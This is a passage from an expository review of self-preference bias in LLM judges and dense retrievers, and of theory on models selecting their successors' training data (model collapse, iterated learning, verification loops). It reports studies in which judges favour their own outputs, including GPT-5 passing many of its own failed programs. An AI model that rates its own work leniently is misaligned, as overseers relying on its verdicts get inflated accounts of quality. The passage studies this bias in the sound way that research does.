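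Researchers can avoid gold judges by having different judges score the same text. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models compare pairs of one another's answers, with each pair shown in both orders. No judge scored its own text, so the experiment measured preference for the judge's family. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each family won, counting a tie as half a win. The researchers calculated the differences before rounding.

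| Family that wrote the answer | Same-family judge | Average of the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 |

Relative to the other judges, Yi's judge favoured Yi's answers as much as Qwen's judge favoured Qwen's. It gave Yi's answers slightly less than half the wins, so a simple count would show no favouritism, but the other judges gave them far fewer. Awuni and colleagues also had human verdicts for some of the pairs, and taking these into account did not reduce the preference. The two people who gave the verdicts agreed on only two-thirds of the items, so they could still have missed small differences in quality.

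### The evidence for low perplexity

A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model mostly samples tokens to which it assigns high probability. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) propose that judges favour low-perplexity text whoever wrote it, and that self-preference is a side effect.

They tested this on Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people had compared answers from two models. For each judge, they computed the perplexity of both answers given the user's question and grouped the pairs by the difference. Within each group, they compared how often the judge and the people chose the first answer. If the judge favours low-perplexity answers only because they are better, people should favour them as strongly.

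Wataoka and colleagues could compute perplexities for six of their eight judges, all open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Four of the six (two sizes of Vicuna, Koala and an OpenAssistant model) favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models did too in a further test. The researchers then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. For the same four judges, the preference for low perplexity was about equally strong in both groups. This is the best evidence for their explanation, because a judge that favoured only its own writing would not be expected to favour predictable text by other models.

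They present these results as curves and do not quantify the effect. They also could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had by far the largest self-preference in their study. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when people preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when people preferred the other answer. They measure bias as the difference between these rates, which is 0.520.

That figure probably overstates GPT-4's favouritism, because the measure treats every human choice as correct. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 900 of 1,000 pairs, and people pick the worse answer 10% of the time. People then choose GPT-4's answer 820 times, correctly in 810 cases, and the other answer 180 times, correctly in 90. A judge that always picked the better answer would agree with people 98.8% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second, so the measure would give it a bias of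 0.49. In the real data, people chose GPT-4's answer in 88% of pairs, so this problem could be serious.

### Do judges recognise their own writing?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) proposes instead that a judge favours its own text because it recognises the text as its own. The study used news summaries written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4 picked out its own summary from a pair with 73.5% accuracy. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%.

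The researchers then produced many versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 that differed in how well they recognised their own summaries. The better a version was at this, the more strongly it preferred those summaries, and the relationship was roughly linear. Versions trained instead on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the number of vowels, fell on the same line. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation cannot prove that recognition causes preference. Recognition and low perplexity may also overlap as explanations, since a model might recognise its own text partly by how predictable it is.

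They had no human ratings of the summaries, but they could still show that some judges were biased. If two models judge the same pairs of summaries fairly, the shares they give to their own summaries should add up to 100%. The sums were higher, so at least one judge in each pair of models was overrating its own summaries. The same check works for Qwen and Llama in the DBG example, where 52.3% and 50.0% add up to 102.3%. It measures the total bias but not how much comes from each judge.

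Telling a judge that a text is its own can raise the score it gives, even if the text contains no clues to authorship. Chae and colleagues had ten recent models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then rate one another's choices from 1 to 7. Because the models wrote nothing, no judge could favour its own phrasing. Self-preference disappeared after the researchers accounted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave one of two neighbouring scores at least 81% of the time. However, judges rated a selection about 0.4 points higher when the researchers labelled it "your own selection" than when they labelled it the work of another language model, whether or not the label was true.

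*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a medical study, found that revealing which model had written each answer reduced self-preference by about 8%. Labels therefore don't always affect self-preference in the same way, and hiding them doesn't remove it. Web pages rarely have such labels, so a filter's preference would have to come from the text.

### What remains at similar perplexity

If low perplexity were the whole explanation, a judge should treat its own text and other models' text alike when both are equally predictable. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with judges that decided whether an answer met a specific requirement. A program could determine the correct verdict for LiveCodeBench, which consists of programming problems with tests, and for IFEval, which consists of instructions such as "use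 no commas". For HealthBench, which covers medical conversations, they treated the majority verdict of five models as correct.

They looked only at requirements that an answer had failed, and calculated

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

On LiveCodeBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly passed 29.7% of its own failed programs and 16.6% of those by unrelated models, a ratio of 1.78, where 1 would mean no self-preference. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of its own and 1.9% of those by unrelated models, a ratio of 20. GPT-5 makes few mistakes, and those may be harder to spot, which could raise its ratio. But when the researchers compared only programs that were similarly hard for the judges, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty groups.

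For the nine judges with open weights, Pombal and colleagues then grouped all answers by their perplexity under each judge. The table gives the ratio for the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity. The last two columns come from a separate test, in which they asked each judge whether it had written the answer.

| Benchmark | Lowest-perplexity quarter | Judge recognised its own answer | Judge did not recognise it |
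|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

The LiveCodeBench results count against perplexity as a full explanation and fit the recognition account well. The evidence from the other benchmarks is weaker, since the ratio among low-perplexity answers was barely above 1 on HealthBench and below 1 on IFEval. The low-perplexity group also covers a quarter of all answers, and the judge's own answers may be mostly the most predictable ones within it. The other three quarters contained too few of the judge's own answers for a reliable comparison. The recognition result could also have another cause, because a judge that thinks a faulty program is correct may be more likely both to pass it and to claim it as its own.

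Awuni and colleagues tested likelihood with a regression instead of comparing groups. A judge's perplexity was about 2 for answers from its own model family and about 4 for answers from other families. When they added the two answers' difference in likelihood to the regression, the estimated effect of belonging to the judge's family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant. They caution that this doesn't mean predictability causes 61% of the preference. Training on similar data, for example, could make a family's text both more predictable to its judge and closer to what that judge rates highly. They computed likelihood from only the first 400 characters of each answer.

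Perplexity also does not fully account for judges' preferences between languages. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (*Fairness or Fluency?*, 2026) gave judges a correct and an incorrect answer to the same exam question, one in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. When the question was in English, most judges leaned towards the English answer, although the prompt told them to ignore language. For M-Prometheus-14B, a judge built for multilingual use, preference correlated with the difference in log perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, explaining 9–16% of the variation. The judge still favoured English when the difference in perplexity was the same. Language explained the most variation beyond perplexity for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba.

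This experiment measures a preference for English, not for the judge's own text. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rephrase the answers to fit the judge's style before measuring perplexity, which adds noise and may make the correlation too low. Still, the experiment suggests that a filter based on verdicts can disadvantage a language even if its developers correct for perplexity.

### The same dispute about search engines

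Search researchers have debated a similar question. A dense retriever turns a query and each document into lists of numbers, then ranks the documents by how well their numbers match the query's. Several dense retrievers rank a language model's rewrite of a passage above the human original, even though the two mean the same thing.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Trap*, attribute this preference to low perplexity. They had Llama 2 rewrite documents at several temperatures, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Rewrites at lower temperatures had lower perplexity, and the retriever ANCE gave them higher relevance scores. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 in each of three document collections.

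Wang and colleagues estimated the causal effect of perplexity on relevance score by comparing human originals with Llama 2's rewrites in a two-stage regression. With only two kinds of document, this essentially means dividing the difference in relevance score by the difference in perplexity. If rewriting lowers perplexity by 10 and raises the score by 0.2, the estimated effect is −0.02 per unit of perplexity. The estimates were negative and statistically significant for 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and collection. Wang and colleagues describe the effect as relatively weak but note that a small advantage can change a ranking.

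The calculation assumes that rewriting affects the score only through perplexity. If Llama 2 also made the passages more formal or better organised, and the retriever scored them higher for that, the estimate would still attribute the entire gain to perplexity. The temperature experiment is more convincing because Llama 2 wrote all the versions, although temperature also changes the wording.

Xion and Nejdl (2026) re-evaluated this preference in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* and found that it depended heavily on the retriever's training. They mixed human passages with Llama 2's rewrites and checked which version of the right passage came first. The table shows their results for four versions of the retriever Contriever on Natural Questions, a set of questions with answers in Wikipedia. The preference score is the difference between the two percentages,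 divided by their average. A positive score means the retriever favoured human text.

| Fine-tuning data | Human version first | Llama 2 version first | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 19.6% | +17.7 |
| MS MARCO, a general search dataset | 25.9% | 32.5% | −22.6 |
| Natural Questions, human passages | 41.7% | 14.6% | +96.4 |
| Natural Questions, Llama 2 rewrites | 22.1% | 36.7% | −49.7 |

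The last two versions started from the same model and differed only in whether people or a machine had written the training passages. Training on machine-written passages can therefore teach a retriever to prefer them. But a retriever doesn't always prefer the kind of text it was trained on. Contriever favoured the rewrites of SciFact, a set of scientific claims, after fine-tuning on the human passages. One of the four retrievers strongly favoured the rewrites of Natural Questions before fine-tuning, but favoured the human passages after training on those rewrites.

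Xion and Nejdl also checked whether the passage with lower perplexity for the retriever got the higher relevance score. This happened about half the time, as it would by chance, and only 42.2% of the time for the original Contriever on SciFact. However, a retriever doesn't normally predict words, so to measure perplexity they had to attach a prediction layer from the language model BERT to a network that further training had since changed. The perplexities may therefore be inaccurate, which makes this test weaker evidence than the fine-tuning results.

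These retrievers are much smaller than most LLM judges, but they resemble quality classifiers such as FineWeb-Edu's, which also represent text as lists of numbers. Mixtral wrote most of the *GneissWeb* classifier's examples of good text, much as Llama 2 wrote the passages for the last version of Contriever. The *GneissWeb* classifier may therefore also favour machine-written pages, whatever their perplexity.

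### What a filter with this preference would let in

A raw-likelihood filter that keeps low-perplexity pages will favour text written by models in the scorer's own family, because the scorer predicts that text best. A filter that keeps high-perplexity pages, like the one Ankner and colleagues used on the Pile, will tend to remove such text.

A modest preference in a model's verdicts could have a large effect on a strict filter. Awuni and colleagues found an average preference of 6.7 points across the four families. Suppose a scorer has a similar preference for machine-written pages and picks them over equally good human pages 56.7% of the time. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, the machine-written pages score about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on average. A threshold that 10% of the human pages pass would then admit about 15% of the machine-written ones.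 If machine-written pages made up 20% of the pool, they would make up about 27% of the filtered corpus.

The real effect could be smaller. Web pages differ in quality far more than two answers to the same question do, so the same preference would shift fewer pages across the threshold. Filters also usually score pages one at a time, and Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was weaker in that setting than in direct comparisons.

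None of these experiments measured how much machine-written text a pretraining filter admits. In the test by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, rewriting by Qwen pushed some pages over the threshold, but the rewrites also imitated Wikipedia. To measure this directly, researchers would need pages on the same subjects written by people and by several families of models. Readers who did not know who wrote each page would rate its quality, and the researchers would compare how often the filter kept human and machine-written pages of equal quality. Repeating this with scorers from different families would show whether each scorer favours text from its own family or all of them favour machine-written text.

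### Judges from other families

The usual remedy is to use a judge from a different family, which has none of its own text to favour, or a panel of judges, which gives each member's preference less weight. On LiveCodeBench, Pombal and colleagues combined the verdicts of five models from different families by majority vote. The ratio fell from 20 to 4.2 for GPT-5's answers and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet's. On IFEval, none of the changes was statistically significant.

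Voting works best when judges make different mistakes, because a majority vote cannot correct an error that most of the panel shares. Pombal and colleagues checked whether judges' mistakes differed by using requirements that every model's answer had failed, so "fail" was always the right verdict. The judges agreed more often than chance would predict, which means they were wrongly passing some of the same answers. Across possible panels on IFEval and LiveCodeBench, the number of model families in a panel also had little or no connection with its members' average self-preference.

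The choice of model families for the judges can also affect the result. Awuni and colleagues compared a panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates to a balanced panel of all four families, and the outcome changed in 18.5% of comparisons. Models from different families aren't necessarily independent, because developers often train models on similar data or on another model's output. Chen and colleagues found that training two different models on the same dataset reduced both models' preference for their own answers over the other's. That could make the models fairer to each other without making either fairer to human writing.

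The main limitation of switching judges in a web filter is that models from every family may share a preference for machine-written prose. If they do, replacing a Llama judge with a Qwen judge will change which model's text benefits most but still leave human writing at a disadvantage. In the experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, all three models preferred their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was a human one, though the human summaries may have been worse, since nobody rated them. Comparing the judges with one another would not reveal a shared preference, so developers would need ratings from human readers.

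## What does theory predict when each model chooses its successor's data?

If each model favours text to which it already assigns high probability, theory predicts that common kinds of text will increasingly replace rare ones from round to round. Adding original human text in every round limits the loss of rare text. Random errors can shrink, because a successor can learn the right pattern when most examples are correct. If an outside judge selects the text, the models gradually come to match that judge, including its mistakes. These predictions come from simple mathematical models, most of which assume that a successor learns its training data perfectly.

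### Three kinds of document

Suppose a corpus consists of 60% news reports, 30% forum posts and 10% stories in a dialect, and a model learns these shares exactly. Suppose also that each kind has the same number of possible documents, all equally likely, so the model gives any news report six times the probability of any dialect story. The model writes a new corpus, and a program weights each document by the probability the model gives it. If $p_i$ is the share of kind $i$, its share in the successor's training data is

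$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^2}{\sum_j p_j^2}$$

The squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives shares of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. If the successor then does the same with its own output and probabilities, the shares become 0.94, 0.06 and 0.001. The ratio of news to dialect squares each time, from 6 to 36 to 1,296, so the bias against dialect grows from one model to the next.

The table compares this rule with three others. Each cell gives the shares of news, forum posts and dialect stories.

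| What the successor trains on | Round 1 | Round 2 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output, weighted by its probability | 0.78 / 0.20 / 0.02 | 0.94 / 0.06 / 0.001 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| The original corpus, weighted by the newest model's probability | 0.78 / 0.20 / 0.02 | 0.89 / 0.11 / 0.004 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| Half original corpus, half weighted output | 0.69 / 0.25 / 0.06 | 0.74 / 0.21 / 0.05 | 0.77 / 0.17 / 0.05 |
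| The model's output, divided by the square root of its probability | 0.47 / 0.33 / 0.19 | 0.40 / 0.34 / 0.26 | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 |

Going back to the original human text in each round only slows the loss if the newest model decides how much each document counts. Mixing in unweighted original text stops it. If half of every round's data has the original make-up, dialect can't fall below 5%, whatever the model does with the other half.

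The last rule favours less probable text and makes the shares more equal. The high-perplexity filter that Ankner and colleagues used on the Pile tends to do the same. Equal shares aren't necessarily better, since the rule would increase spam's share just as much if spam were the rare kind. Real filters seldom weight pages exactly by probability, so the example shows the direction of the change better than its speed.

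### Losing rare text by chance

Rare text can also disappear without any filter. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, separates this random loss, called drift, from selection. Suppose a model generates $M$ words to replace a corpus, and a certain word has frequency $p$. The probability that the word is missing from the new text is

$$(1-p)^M$$

A word that occurs once in 100,000 words has a 37% chance of being missing from 100,000 generated words, but only about a 0.005% chance of being missing from a million. Its expected frequency doesn't change from round to round. But if it goes missing, and the next model gives unseen words a probability of zero, it can't return.

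A larger corpus weakens drift but not selection. If the model in the example wrote a million documents without any weighting, chance would typically move the dialect's share by about 0.03 percentage points. Weighting by probability would lower the share by almost eight points, regardless of the number of documents. Researchers could also distinguish drift from selection by running the same loop several times. Drift would remove different rare words in each run, whereas selection would mostly remove the same ones.

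Selection can also preserve structure in text that would otherwise be lost. Riis compares "descriptive" publication, in which models publish what they generate, with "normative" publication, which rewards qualities such as correctness or novelty. Under descriptive publication, the public text loses its longer-range structure until only the last few words help predict the next one. If the normative rule requires structure that such short contexts can't produce, that structure persists.

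Riis proves this for n-gram models, which predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words, and only for normative rules that change smoothly. In a demonstration with Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, the selection filter favoured continuations that the model could keep extending without falling back on shorter contexts. This kept the longer contexts in use but made the text more repetitive.

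### Filtering the same corpus repeatedly

Filtering a corpus a second time removes nothing more if the scorer and the threshold stay the same, because every page that passed the first time gets the same score again. (The first section's example, in which a second pass cut dialect to 2.7%, assumed that the filter would pass the same fractions again, as it might if it decided partly at random.) A rule that instead keeps the top half of the remaining pages each time leaves about 3% of the corpus after five rounds. A new scorer can also reject pages that the previous one accepted, even at the same threshold.

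Young (2025), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, proposes using a new scorer in each round to remove harmful text from pretraining data. (The revised version cites work from 2026, so it is newer than the date suggests.) A developer trains a model $M_n$ on the corpus $C_n$. The model scores every document for harmfulness according to a written set of principles, $\phi$, and the developer keeps only the documents below a threshold $\tau$:

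$$C_{n+1} = \{d \in C_n : \text{Score}(M_n, d, \phi) < \tau\}$$

The developer then trains a new model on the remaining documents and repeats the process until the corpus is what Young calls self-consistent, meaning that a model trained on it accepts every document in it.

Young proves that the process must converge. The corpus starts with a finite number of documents and never gains any, so it can shrink only a finite number of times. The proof uses nothing else, so it would also hold if the scorer rejected harmless documents and kept harmful ones. Even an empty corpus is self-consistent, because a model has nothing in it to reject. Convergence is therefore no evidence that the final corpus is good, and Young acknowledges that the result guarantees self-consistency, not agreement with human values.

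A second result is that if each round removes a fraction $p$ of the remaining harmful documents, a fraction $(1-p)^n$ of the original number is left after $n$ rounds. Young infers that repeated filtering can help even if the filter does not improve from round to round. That is true only if each new model catches some of the documents that earlier models missed, because an unchanged filter would remove nothing after the first round. The same arithmetic applies to mistakes. If each new model wrongly rejected 5% of the remaining good dialect stories, only about 60% of them would be left after ten rounds, and the procedure has no way to restore the rest.

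Young gives a reason to expect later models to be at least as good as earlier ones at spotting harmful text. Obviously harmful text would look anomalous to a model trained on clean text. But once earlier rounds have removed most of the dialect stories, the remaining ones would look anomalous too. If later models relied on this signal, they would have the same weakness as a perplexity filter, which can reject harmless text because it is unusual.

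### A bound that fails

Young also offers a limit on how much useful text the process can lose. Let $H$ be the set of harmful documents, $U$ the set of useful ones, and $B$ the documents that belong to both. If $S$ is the fraction of harmful documents removed and $K$ the fraction of useful documents kept, the claimed bound is

$$K \geq 1 - S\,\frac{|B|}{|U|}$$

This is wrong. Suppose we have 100 harmful documents and 100 useful ones, with 50 documents in both groups, and we remove exactly those 50. Half the harmful documents are gone, so $S = 0.5$, and $|B|/|U|$ is also 0.5. The bound implies that at least 75% of the useful documents remain, but only 50% do.

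The proof is meant to cover the worst case, in which every removed document is useful as well as harmful. It then multiplies the number of removed documents by $|B|/|H|$, which is the proportion of useful documents in an average sample of harmful ones. The figure of 75% is therefore what a developer would get on average by removing 50 harmful documents at random. If the filter removes only harmful documents, the correct bound is

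$$K \geq 1 - \frac{\min(S|H|,\,|B|)}{|U|}$$

which gives 50% in the example. No such limit holds if the filter also removes harmless documents by mistake.

Young suggests a gentler version that lowers a document's weight instead of deleting it. The model compares pairs of documents, and each document's weight is multiplied by the fraction of comparisons it wins. A document with both harmful and useful content could then survive at a low weight. But the reductions compound over rounds. If two documents start with equal weight and win 40% and 60% of their comparisons, the first has two-thirds of the second's weight after one round and less than 2% after ten, unless the win rates even out as the corpus changes. Young did no experiments and asks researchers who can pretrain models to test the idea.

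### When people choose among a model's outputs

The same multiplication appears in a theory of generated data. The image generator Midjourney typically makes four pictures for a prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge. A public dataset called JourneyDB collected these chosen pictures, so a model trained on it learns partly from users' choices. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when developers repeat this cycle of generating, choosing and training.

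In their model, a generator with probabilities $p_t$ produces $K$ candidates, and the chance of choosing candidate $x$ is proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r$ is a fixed reward. The successor learns the distribution of the chosen candidates. When $K$ is very large, this gives

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

If the reward is the logarithm of the model's own probability, the right-hand side becomes the squaring rule from the three-document example. With fewer candidates, the shares change less. Choosing between two candidates by this reward would move the shares to 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04 in one round, instead of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

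Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the successor trains only on chosen outputs, the average of $e^{r}$ rises each round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of $e^{r}$. The variance eventually falls to zero, leaving only outputs with the highest reward. Those outputs can still vary. If news and forum posts shared the highest reward, they would keep their original two-to-one ratio, and only the dialect stories would disappear.

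Adding original data keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose a fraction $s$ of each round's training data consists of chosen outputs and the rest comes from the original distribution. As long as $s$ is below $1/K$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution never exceeds

$$\log_2\frac{1-s}{1-sK}$$

With four candidates and chosen outputs making up 10% of the training data, the limit is 0.58 bits. At 25% or more, the theorem gives no limit, although the original data still keeps rare kinds from vanishing.

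In an experiment with small photographs from ten classes, such as planes and cats, the reward was a classifier's confidence in its own answer, whatever that answer was. Although this rule included no preferred class, the class shares became more and more unequal over repeated rounds because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When the training data contained two real images for every chosen image, the shares stayed roughly equal, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

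The theory assumes that the successor can learn any distribution exactly and that the reward never changes. But in self-filtering, the reward changes with each new model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the analysis to preferences that change with the model and identifies drifting preferences as a risk in addition to the loss of diversity.

### When a correct majority outvotes the errors

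Errors can also shrink from one model to the next. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, study a generator that sorts examples into two classes and gets a fraction $p$ of them wrong. A verifier keeps a correctly labelled example with probability $\phi$ and a wrongly labelled one with probability $\psi$. The successor can learn the right rule if correct examples outnumber wrong ones in what the verifier keeps:

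$$(1-p)\,\phi > p\,\psi \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

Without a filter, both probabilities are 1 and the limit is one half. A successor trained on labels that are 30% wrong can therefore make far fewer mistakes than the model that wrote them, because correct labels on similar examples outnumber the wrong ones. If that successor then scores the next round's data, it does so with a lower error rate than its predecessor.

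This works only if the errors are random. If the first scorer labels every good dialect story as bad, those stories have no majority of correct labels, and the successor learns the mistake as a rule. The error rate could be 30% in both cases, so a developer can't tell from overall accuracy whether the errors are likely to shrink.

An imperfect verifier raises the error rate that the successor can tolerate. If the verifier keeps 80% of examples with correct labels and 20% of those with wrong labels, the limit is 80%. If 70 of 100 examples have wrong labels, this verifier keeps 14 of them and 24 of the 30 correct ones, so most of the remaining examples are correct.

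Self-preference lowers the limit again. Pombal and colleagues tested how often GPT-5 passed faulty programs. At those rates, if it also accepted 95% of correct programs, the limit would be 98% for unrelated models' programs and 71% for its own. This calculation probably still overstates how well self-checking works, since real programming errors aren't random.

Feng and colleagues proved their result for a single round with unlimited data, two classes with bell-shaped distributions, simple linear models, and a verifier that judges each example independently. Under these conditions, the successor goes from perfectly accurate just below the limit to wrong on every example just above it. With real data, the change would be more gradual.

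Their experiments suggest that a model's own perplexity can be a poor verifier. They trained a transformer to calculate the eigenvalues of five-by-five matrices and had it produce 50 candidate answers for each matrix. At least one candidate was within 1% of the correct answer for 60.4% of the matrices. The candidate with the lowest perplexity was that close for only 19.2%, slightly below the 20.2% the model achieved when it wrote one answer, choosing the most probable token at each step. A stronger model wasn't always a better verifier. A successor trained on Llama 2's news summaries performed worse when Llama 3 selected the summaries than when Llama 2 did.

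### Learning the verifier's mistakes

A verifier that helps in the first round may not go on helping. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study many rounds of generating, verifying and retraining in linear regression, where a model estimates the coefficients that relate a number $y$ to some inputs $x$. The verifier has its own approximate idea of the coefficients, $\theta_c$, and accepts a generated example if $y$ is close enough to what $\theta_c$ predicts:

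$$|y - x^\top \theta_c| \leq r\|x\| + \sigma_c$$

Here $r$ sets how strict the verifier is and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. Yi and colleagues prove that the retrained model moves towards $\theta_c$, and converges to it if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the limit.

Suppose the true value of a coefficient is 10, the verifier's value is 9, and a model trained on a little real data estimates 13. If each round halves the distance to the verifier's value, the estimates are 13, 11, 10, 9.5, 9.25 and so on towards 9. The error falls from 3 to 1 to 0, then grows towards 1. A developer who stopped after two rounds would conclude that verification had fixed the model, but further rounds would introduce a new error. If the starting estimate had been 10.5, the model would have ended up worse than it began, with an error close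 to 1 instead of 0.5.

An estimate from a small sample is partly random. The verifier improves the estimate by rejecting examples that don't fit its criteria, which reduces the randomness but also introduces the verifier's bias. Early on, the reduction in randomness can outweigh the added bias, but the bias would remain even if the randomness fell to zero.

Yi and colleagues also tried this with a network that generates images of handwritten digits, first trained on only 500 real images. A verifier trained on 60,000 real images kept the most realistic tenth of the generated images of each digit. After 40 rounds, the network scored 21.17 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, close to the 17.56 of a network trained on all 60,000 real images. With weaker verifiers, quality levelled off early or got worse. The researchers selected images separately for each digit because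 digits that are easy to generate would otherwise have dominated the training data, a problem Ferbach and colleagues observed with classes of photographs.

In this theory the verifier is separate from the model and never changes. If the model acted as its own verifier in the regression example, the centre $\theta_c$ would be the model's current estimate. The filter would reject examples equally on both sides of that estimate, so a model that estimated 13 would on average stay at 13. The improvement with a separate verifier comes from information that the model lacks.

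### Does self-verification prevent collapse or cause it?

Two recent results seem to contradict each other. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can avoid collapse by filtering its output with its own confidence scores, even if all the training data is synthetic. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves that selection can cause collapse even in a setting that would otherwise be stable.

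Qiao and colleagues consider organisations such as hospitals, which can't share their records and so check generated data only against their own. In the mathematical version, a program fits a bell curve to a pool of data, draws new examples from the curve, adds some or all of them to the pool and refits the curve. If it adds every example, the expected variance settles near its original value, at about 98% of it with 100 examples per round. If it adds only the examples closest to some target, the average moves to the target and the variance falls to zero. The original data stays in the pool but makes up less and less of it.

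The variance falls roughly as a power of the number of rounds. If the power were one half, the variance would drop to about a tenth of its starting value after 100 rounds and a hundredth after 10,000, so most of the loss comes early. The proof assumes a single target and a starting point near it, so it doesn't cover a verifier that accepts several very different kinds of example.

Fu and colleagues use "collapse" to mean a progressive decline in performance as errors build up, while Qiao and colleagues use it to mean the disappearance of variety. A loop can lose variety without building up errors. In the three-document example, a model that ends up writing only news reports may write them very well, even though the other two kinds of document have disappeared.

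The filters also differ. Fu and colleagues use confidence to remove unreliable outputs, whereas Qiao and colleagues reward closeness to one narrow target. How similar the filters are in practice depends on which text the model is confident about. If it is equally confident about news and dialect stories of the same quality, a confidence filter can remove errors without changing the mix of the two. If it is less confident about dialect, the filter will also select against dialect, as the classifier's confidence did with the photographs.

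Qiao and colleagues tested their explanation by training image generators for ten rounds, with ten organisations each holding an unrepresentative set of real photographs. Keeping the generated images closest to the centre of one organisation's set gave less variety and worse image quality than keeping images at random (a score of 116 against 106, where lower is better). Scoring images against all ten sets lowered the score to 71, without the organisations sharing their photographs. Whether selection helped or harmed therefore depended on how much of the real range of images its reference covered.

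### What chains of learners converge to

When a model writes its successor's training data, its biases can reach the successor even if nobody selects among the texts. Research on the evolution of language has a theory of this process, called iterated learning. One person learns a language from another's sentences, then produces the sentences that a third person learns from, and so on.

In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) model a chain of learners, each hearing sentences from the one before. A learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every language. After hearing the sentences, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish prove that the chance of a learner speaking a given language eventually equals that language's prior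 probability, whatever language the chain started with.

For two languages, A and B, the long-run probability of A is

$$\pi_A = \frac{q_{AB}}{q_{AB} + q_{BA}}$$

where $q_{AB}$ is the chance that someone who learns from a speaker of B picks A, and $q_{BA}$ is the chance of the reverse. Suppose every learner gives A a prior of 0.8 and hears only one word before choosing. Speakers of A use the word "a" 90% of the time and "b" 10% of the time, and speakers of B do the opposite. A learner who hears "a" picks A with probability 0.97, and one who hears "b" picks it with probability 0.31. This gives $q_{AB} = 0.374$ and $q_{BA} = 0.094$, so $\pi_A$ is 0.8, the same as the prior. If the first speaker uses B, the probability that B survives is 63% after one learner, 43% after two and 32% after three, and it eventually levels off at 20%.

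Each learner in this chain uses the prior to fill in what the data leaves open, and over many learners these small adjustments replace the original data, even though no learner rejects B or makes a mistake in reasoning. Hearing more words slows the change but doesn't alter the end result. But *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) shows that steadily increasing the amount of data by a little each generation can preserve the original language.

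The outcome is different if learners always pick the most probable language instead of drawing at random. In the same example, they would pick A after hearing "a" and B after hearing "b", so the chain would spend half its time on each language, although the prior favours A by four to one. If the prior for A were 0.95, they would pick A whatever they heard, and B would disappear. Picking the most probable language can therefore hide a bias or exaggerate it, depending on how much data each learner gets.

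*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) treats repeated training of a language model on its own text as iterated learning, with the model's built-in tendencies as the prior. These include a preference for frequent patterns, which comes from next-token training, and a preference for simple ones. Ren and colleagues had earlier studied iterated learning using in-context learning, in which a model learns from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that iterated learning gradually amplifies subtle biases in language models' priors.

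The theorem by Griffiths and Kalish doesn't apply exactly to language models. Training produces one set of weights that fits the data well, which is probably closer to picking the most probable language than to drawing one at random. Amplification could then go beyond the model's prior. Measuring how far real models drift requires experiments that track biases over several generations.

### How much human data is enough?

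All these loops become more stable when new human data enters them. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give a bound on how much. In each round, $m$ examples with human labels and $k$ examples with the current model's labels join the training data. The bound depends on $\delta$, the largest gap that can arise between the bias of a model's predictions and the bias of the data it was trained on. However many rounds there are, the total increase in bias is at most

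$$\delta\,\frac{m+k}{m}$$

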